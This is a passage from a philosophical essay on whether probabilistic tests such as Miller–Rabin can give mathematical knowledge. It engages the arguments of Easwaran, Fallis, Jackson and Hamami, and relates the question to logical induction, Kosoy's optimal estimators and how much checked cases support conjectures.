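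Easwaran had considered this move. He replied that the reader's steps differ from the author's, and that the author gives the reader evidence rather than an argument. The fractions example answers the first complaint well. The second is stronger, because in Jackson's version the reader would be just as well off if the author had suggested the number without testing it. Anyone who hears the result from that reader has to trust them or run the test again, whereas anyone can check a certificate once it has been found.

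But running the test again takes little effort, so the loss to the community is modest. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis (2013) accepts that he had overlooked collective goals, but denies that transferability explains the complete rejection of probabilistic proofs. That seems right. Easwaran himself describes transferability as a minor improvement in the quality of a body of knowledge, which natural scientists give up in exchange for much more knowledge. Transferability is a good reason to prefer a certificate when one is available. Nobody has one for the number written as 8,177,207 ones, and a repeatable test is better than no evidence.

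### Is a pass evidence that a proof exists?

Jackson (2018), in *What is a Theorem?*, tries to close the remaining gap by proposing that mathematicians may cite a statement as a theorem if and only if the community accepts that a proof of it exists. A composite n passes for at most a quarter of its bases, so passing for any (n − 1)/4 + 1 different bases would prove that n is prime. This proof would be too long to complete for a large n, but each round of Miller–Rabin performs one randomly chosen step of it. Jackson concludes that a pass is evidence that a proof exists, and not just evidence that n is prime. Evidence of primality alone would support only a conjecture.

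This distinction makes no difference for primes. "n is prime" is decidable, meaning that a finite computation settles it. If the statement is true, that computation is a proof. Any evidence for it, whether from Miller–Rabin or from a rumour, is therefore equally good evidence that a proof exists. Someone who has tested nothing and has a credence of 1/355 that a random odd 1024-bit number is prime should have the same credence that a proof of its primality exists. The same goes for a credence of 1/10 that a distant digit of π is 7.

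The distinction between being true and being provable matters for claims about infinitely many numbers. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A counterexample would prove it false, but if it is true, it might still have no proof from the usual axioms. Evidence that it is true therefore need not be equally strong evidence that it has a proof.

Jackson's remaining argument appeals to consistency. Mathematicians accept the four-colour theorem and the primality of 2^43,112,609 − 1 because computers did the checking. Their trust in the computers rests on experience, since a material defect or an electromagnetic pulse could corrupt any run. Jackson imagines a mathematician, Mel, who ignores this tiny risk but won't accept an equally tiny risk that the test chose unlucky bases. He argues that if Mel accepts the first risk, Mel should accept the second.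 He leaves open how many rounds of the test are needed, but suggests starting from an estimate of how often computers mislead us when they run deterministic algorithms.

This is a persuasive argument about how confident to be. Mel can still point out that a hardware fault is a malfunction, which someone could find and correct. When a composite passes because of unlucky bases, every step was correct, so there is nothing to repair. Fallis would ask why that matters when the two risks are equally small. The difference does seem to matter a great deal in a well-known case from epistemology.

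### The lottery

A ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets will almost certainly lose. Yet most epistemologists deny that its owner knows before the draw that it will lose, and it would be odd for the owner to say flatly "this ticket is a loser". If the owner knew, there would be no point in keeping the ticket. Making the odds longer doesn't seem to turn the owner's belief into knowledge.

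Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, uses this to argue that the test can't give knowledge that n is prime. Suppose Alice knows from the test alone that n is prime. Since she also knows that a prime has no witnesses, she can deduce, for each base, that it is not a witness. In a lottery where a player draws a base at random and wins if it is a witness, Alice would then know in advance that every ticket loses, purely on probabilistic evidence. Hamami compares this to an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black, and k random draws with replacement have all come up white. He expects us to deny that anyone knows the next ball won't be black.

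The main reply is that the test's result depends on whether n is prime, whereas the owner of a lottery ticket has the same evidence whether the ticket wins or loses. If n is composite, one of the rounds will almost certainly find a witness, so Alice's evidence will be different. Easwaran makes this point, and so does Paseau (2023) in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*. Paseau adds that none of the leading theories of knowledge reserves mathematical knowledge for people who have a proof or have heard of one. The theories either allow other evidence, for example by asking for a reliable process, or don't apply to mathematics at all. The reply requires "the probability of a pass if n is composite" to have a meaning even when n is prime. Standard probability theory leaves that undefined, but Halpern and Pucella define it using impossible worlds.

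Hamami agrees that Alice's belief in "n is prime" tracks the truth. He denies this for "b is not a witness", because if b were a witness and the run happened to pick only liars, Alice would still believe that b was not a witness. But this argument holds the result of the run fixed. If b is a witness, n is composite, and the run would very probably have shown that. The chance that Alice forms a false belief about b is at most 4^−k, the same bound as for her belief about n. Whether a lottery ticket wins has no such connection with its owner's evidence. For the same reason, the urn is more like ordinary sampling than a lottery, and after drawing fifty white balls many people would say without hesitation that all the balls are white.

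Hamami also gives an argument that doesn't depend on tracking. Someone who has seen many black ravens may know that all ravens are black, but Alice knows before she starts that the test sometimes passes composites. He also cites Martin Smith's proposal that evidence justifies a belief only if the belief turning out false despite the evidence would call for an explanation. A winning lottery ticket needs no explanation, because lotteries often have a winner. In Hamami's view, a composite that passes needs none either, because unlucky draws are part of how the test works.

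If a composite number passed one or two rounds of the test, it would be plausible to put this down to chance. If it passed fifty, people would suspect the program or the random number generator long before accepting an accident with a probability of at most 2^−100. People also treat probable primes differently from lottery tickets. They keep a ticket because it might still win, but they make no provision for a probable prime used in encryption being composite.

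Hamami concludes that Alice knows only that n is very probably prime. Easwaran also thinks Alice should say that n is probably a prime, but for a different reason. He objects to calling n "a probable prime" because the phrase suggests a special sort of number, and having passed a test is no more a mathematical property than having been written in red ink. Hamami may be right that Alice can't leave out the "probably", but his conclusion is only about knowledge, and he allows that a passed test can justify her belief.

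## How far does the test serve as a model for uncertainty about other mathematical claims?

People held confident beliefs about large primes long before anybody could test them. In 1644 Marin Mersenne asserted that 2^67 − 1 is prime, but in 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that it is composite. Haim Gaifman, a philosopher and logician who cites Rabin's papers on the primality test, discusses Mersenne's mistake in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). The belief contradicted arithmetic, but it did no more damage than a false belief about a distant island, because the mathematics of the time had few chains of deduction leading from it to anything else Mersenne believed.

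Gaifman addresses logical omniscience by limiting the sentences a reasoner considers. The reasoner's credences have to respect only the implications that can be proved using those sentences. The two-line argument for certainty then fails, because deriving "n is prime" from "1 + 1 = 2" requires sentences outside that limited set. Halpern and Pucella's impossible worlds also block the argument, for a single number and a single test.

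In these terms, a Miller–Rabin witness is a short chain of deduction that ends in "n is composite", and Rabin's theorem shows that every composite has many witnesses. Few mathematical mistakes are as easy to expose as Mersenne's claim that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Schoof's formula gives 727,218 liars for this number among about 1.5 × 10^20 bases, so one round with a random base would have missed the error about once in 200 trillion tries.

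### Is the uncertainty only about the random bases?

A sceptic could object that the test has nothing to do with uncertainty about mathematics, because the bound 4^−k is an ordinary chance that comes from a random number generator. On this view, a program that is short of time never needs to attach a probability to a theorem. It should do whatever arithmetic it can and use random numbers where they help.

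This is right about the bound, but not about the credence. Suppose that fifty rounds are over, so the fifty bases are known and no chance event remains. Either n is prime, or it is a composite for which all fifty bases are liars, and more arithmetic would show which. Somebody who still gives a tiny credence to "composite" is unsure about that arithmetic. The prior also has little to do with the random bases, since it depends on how much work the person has done on n. A blog post, *Probability a number is prime* (2010), gives an extreme case. In principle, one could work out in advance which 200-digit numbers are prime, which would leave the test no uncertainty to reduce. In practice, there is nowhere to store the results. Even with one result on every atom in the universe, the table would stop at numbers of about 80 digits.

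The test can even be run without a random draw. Suppose that someone tests 2^400 − 593 with fifty bases taken from successive blocks of the digits of π. Hardly anyone would be much less confident in the result, but the theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that the bases are chosen at random. Confidence now depends on the belief that the digits of π are unrelated to the liars of a composite number near 2^400. Nobody has proved this, and it is a judgement about facts of arithmetic that only look random.

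The sceptic is right that Miller–Rabin is unusual, because it combines a proved chance with a credence about arithmetic, and most uncertainty about mathematics involves no proved chance.

### Prices for mathematical sentences

Logical induction is a general theory of such credences, which Garrabrant and colleagues treat as prices. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 22 cents represents a credence of 22%.

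An argument of this kind supports standard probability theory. People whose credences break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses them money whatever happens. But in mathematics, a bookmaker can guarantee a customer's loss just by knowing one fact that the customer doesn't. Someone with a credence of 1/355 in "n is prime" will sell a $1 bet on it for less than a cent, and a bookmaker who knows that n is prime will buy as many as possible. Only a logically omniscient customer is safe from this. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement by limiting the bookmaker's computing time.

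In their model, a "deductive process" publishes theorems day by day. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. A market sets a price for every sentence each day. The traders are programs that decide how many shares to buy or sell at that day's prices, and their running time on day n must be polynomial in n. Their orders must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise no price would work for a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents", which traders would want to buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other.

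A trader exploits the market if its losses can never exceed some fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. To value the trader's holdings on day n, one considers every assignment of true and false that is logically compatible with the theorems published so far. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes one by merging more and more traders into a single trader as the days go by and looking for prices at which the merged trader has no reason to trade.

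Two of their results bear on the prime-number example. The first concerns a sequence of sentences, one for each day, that a program can write out in polynomial time. If every sentence is provable, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, and if every sentence is disprovable, it tends to 0. This holds even when the proofs are so long that the deductive process reaches them much later. In the provable case, a trader could buy one share whenever the day's sentence costs less than 90 cents, wait until a proof appears, collect the dollar and start again. If the price fell below 90 cents on infinitely many days, this trader's profits would grow without limit while never more than 90 cents was at risk, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

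The second result covers sentences whose truth values look random to every polynomial-time method. If a proportion p of them is true, and no such method can pick out a subsequence with a different proportion, then a logical inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n tends to p. This is how it comes to give 10% credence to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7. An earlier paper by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues studied the same problem with the Benford test. The task is to estimate the probability that a number far too large to compute begins with the digit 1. By Benford's law for leading digits, the answer should be about 30%.

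### What the theory implies for primes

Suppose a program writes down one number m_n each day in polynomial time. The first result implies that a logical inductor's price for "m_n is prime" on day n gets ever closer to the truth. The number m_n can only have polynomially many digits, and AKS decides primality in time polynomial in the number of digits. A second polynomial-time program can therefore produce m_n, run AKS on it, and output "m_n is prime" if it is, or "1 + 1 = 2" if it isn't. All of these sentences are theorems, so their prices tend to 1. A third program can output "m_n is prime" when m_n is composite, and "1 + 1 = 3" when it is prime. All of these sentences are disprovable, so their prices tend to 0.

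In the theory, the intermediate credences of the Bayesian calculation, such as 1/355 before the test and 74% after five rounds, therefore do not persist. Neither does a 10% credence that a digit of π has a particular value if the sentence for day n is about the nth digit, because a program can compute that digit in polynomial time. The 10% is correct only for positions that grow too fast for the traders to compute the digits in time, such as the 2^(2^n)th digit.

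Primes can supply sentences of this harder kind too. Consider the claim that the 2^n-th prime ends in 3. Nobody knows a way to find that prime in time polynomial in n. Apart from 2 and 5, primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and mathematicians have proved that each ending is equally common in the long run. If no efficient method can do better than this frequency, a logical inductor's price for the claim will tend to 25%. (The trillionth prime, 29,996,224,275,833, does end in 3.)

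But logical induction doesn't determine how confident someone should be after twenty rounds of Miller–Rabin on a particular 1024-bit number. Its guarantees concern the limit, and a logical inductor remains one even if all its prices are changed on finitely many days. It could price "2^400 − 593 is prime" at one cent for the first billion days. Rabin's theorem, by contrast, limits the chance that a composite passes twenty rounds to about one in a trillion, for every composite and on any day.

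The traders also cannot run the test with truly random bases, because Garrabrant and colleagues define them as deterministic programs. The bound 4^−k therefore plays no part in the theory. A trader could take its bases from the digits of π and make money if that method works. Market prices would then come to reflect the method's results because of its record, without any theorem about its error rate.

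Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It also has no method for choosing which questions are worth thinking about. Someone who needs a prime, by contrast, wants to know about one number and can decide how many rounds of the Miller–Rabin test to run.

### Estimates that are best on average

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts from an example much closer to Miller–Rabin. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend bets at ten to one that the number is composite. You can't test it in your head, but you can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. The prime number theorem gives a number of that size about a 6% chance of being prime. Ruling out the three divisors multiplies this by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 22%. At ten to one, the bet is worth taking if that chance is above 1/11, so you accept. The number is 271 × 28,099, so you lose.

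The 22% was still a reasonable credence for someone limited to mental arithmetic, but it would not have been for someone with a phone and a Miller–Rabin program. By Schoof's formula, only 162 of the number's 7.6 million bases are liars, so a single round would almost certainly have shown that it was composite and saved the money.

Kosoy turns this dependence on computing power into a definition. Let k measure the size of the problem, let D_k be a probability distribution over the inputs of that size, and let χ(x) be 1 if the statement about input x is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator P is a polynomial-time program that outputs a number for each x. It is optimal if, for every rival polynomial-time program Q,

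E[(P(x) − χ(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − χ(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over inputs drawn from D_k and ε(k) shrinks faster than one over any power of k. In other words, no efficient program has a noticeably smaller squared error on average. Kosoy also studies versions with other error terms, and versions in which the programs may use random bits or a short string of advice.

Optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the statements given an estimate of about 30% are true. The estimates for two mutually exclusive statements add up to an estimate that one of them is true, and conditional probability and independent events have counterparts. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, a constant estimate of 1/2 is optimal for some statements, even though each one is either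 true or false.

Miller–Rabin fits this definition well. If an estimator may use random bits, it can run k rounds on a k-bit number and output 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. It errs only when a composite passes, so its mean squared error is at most 4^−k, which is negligible in the sense of the definition. AKS has zero error and needs no random bits. So for the problem in Kosoy's opening example, the best polynomial-time estimate is practically always 0 or 1, and the 22% estimate suits someone with much less computing time.

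Kosoy's theory has the same limitation as logical induction, in that the error term can be large for any particular k. It also guarantees accuracy only on average over the chosen distribution, so for numbers picked by an adversary, one still needs Rabin's theorem.

### Conjectures and checked cases

Kosoy notes that direct testing would settle a bet on the number plate in a predictable amount of time. A bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers" is harder to settle. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does.) A search could take arbitrarily long to find an odd one, and could never show that none exists. A proof would settle the bet for anyone certain that the axioms are consistent, but nobody knows in advance whether there is a proof or how long it is. A bet on the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets, is even harder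 to settle, because the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Kosoy doubts that a probability for such a statement means anything. Andrew MacFie, in *Plausibility and Probability in Deductive Reasoning*, models fair bets on unproved statements, but accepts that the odds would be partly subjective.

People become more confident in a conjecture when it survives many checks, and Miller–Rabin seems to work the same way. "n is prime" amounts to the universal claim that no base is a witness, and each round checks one randomly chosen base. How much a check should raise confidence depends on how common counterexamples would be if the claim were false. If they would make up at least a share δ of all cases, then each random check that finds none multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by at least 1/(1 − δ). For Miller–Rabin, δ is 3/4, so the factor is at least 4. For a typical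 conjecture about all whole numbers, nobody has proved any positive lower bound on this share, so the factor could be arbitrarily close to 1.

Primality also shows how much the evidence from random checks depends on how common counterexamples would be if the claim were false. A number n is prime if no number from 2 up to the square root of n divides it. Suppose n is either prime or the product of two different 512-bit primes. In the second case, exactly one of more than 10^153 candidates divides n, so a billion random trial divisions that find no divisor would multiply the odds on "prime" by a factor that exceeds 1 by less than 10^−143. Passing fifty rounds of Miller–Rabin, a sample twenty million times smaller, would multiply the odds by at least 2^100.

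A famous example about prime numbers shows that a claim can hold in every checked case and still be false. The function li(x), the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x, estimates how many primes there are up to x. The estimate is slightly too high for every x from 2 up to at least 10^19, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often. Later work located such a place near 10^316, slightly above the 1024-bit numbers of the earlier examples. Someone who counted the checked cases as if they were rounds of Miller–Rabin would have been practically certain that the estimate is always too high.

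Miller–Rabin is a good model for confidence in some other mathematical claims, because a theorem also limits the chance that an error in them goes undetected. To check whether a large matrix C is the product of A and B, for example, one can draw a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two differ with a probability of at least 1/2. The PCP theorem of 1992 gives a similar guarantee for formal proofs. One can rewrite any such proof, with only a polynomial increase in length, so that a reader who looks at a fixed number of randomly chosen places will reject a false claim at least half the time.

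For conjectures, one might at least ask that credence approach 1 as the checked cases approach all cases. Gaifman proposed this condition in 1964, and it now bears his name. A commenter on the online post *Sphere packing and logical uncertainty* gives the intuition that if a property has held for every number up to some large limit, it probably holds for the rest. But Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can satisfy the condition and also have beliefs that are logically consistent in the limit. Their logical inductors therefore fail it. The probability they assign to a true universal claim that has no proof may stay below 1 forever, even as the deductive process confirms one case after another. The condition also does not determine how much a million checked cases should raise credence.

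### Trusting Miller's version before the proof

Until November 2026, Miller's version of the test combined both kinds of evidence. Suppose that in 2025 a 1024-bit number n had passed with all of the roughly 79,000 prime bases up to 2(ln n)^2. GRH and this result together imply that n is prime, so the credence in "n is prime" should have been at least as high as the credence in GRH. It could reasonably have been higher, since n might be prime, or the test might work, even if GRH were false. But no theorem determined how high the credence in GRH should be.

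The evidence from checked cases was extensive, but it did not reach the numbers for which people wanted the test. David Platt had verified GRH, up to a limited height, for the Dirichlet L-functions of all characters with periods up to 400,000. If all the prime factors of a composite n are above 400,000, the L-functions that Miller's argument needs for n have longer periods than the ones Platt checked. Jonathan Sorenson and Jonathan Webster had shown that every odd composite below about 3.3 × 10^24 has a witness among the first thirteen primes, while Miller's bound at that size allows the smallest witness to be as large as about 6,400. Their range ends at 25-digit numbers, and a 1024-bit number has over 300 digits.

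Somebody who ran fifty rounds with random bases instead did far less work and had a proved error bound that did not depend on GRH. Repeating Miller's version on n also could not remove doubts about GRH, because a second run would have produced the same result.

Logical induction does explain how a reasoner could have come to trust Miller's version without a proof. One of the polynomial-time traders buys "n is prime" whenever n passes with every base up to the bound. Because GRH is true, this trader never buys a false sentence, and this was so even before anyone had proved GRH. The theory gives no number of correct verdicts after which market prices must follow the trader's verdicts. Alpöge's proof made a record of correct verdicts unnecessary.
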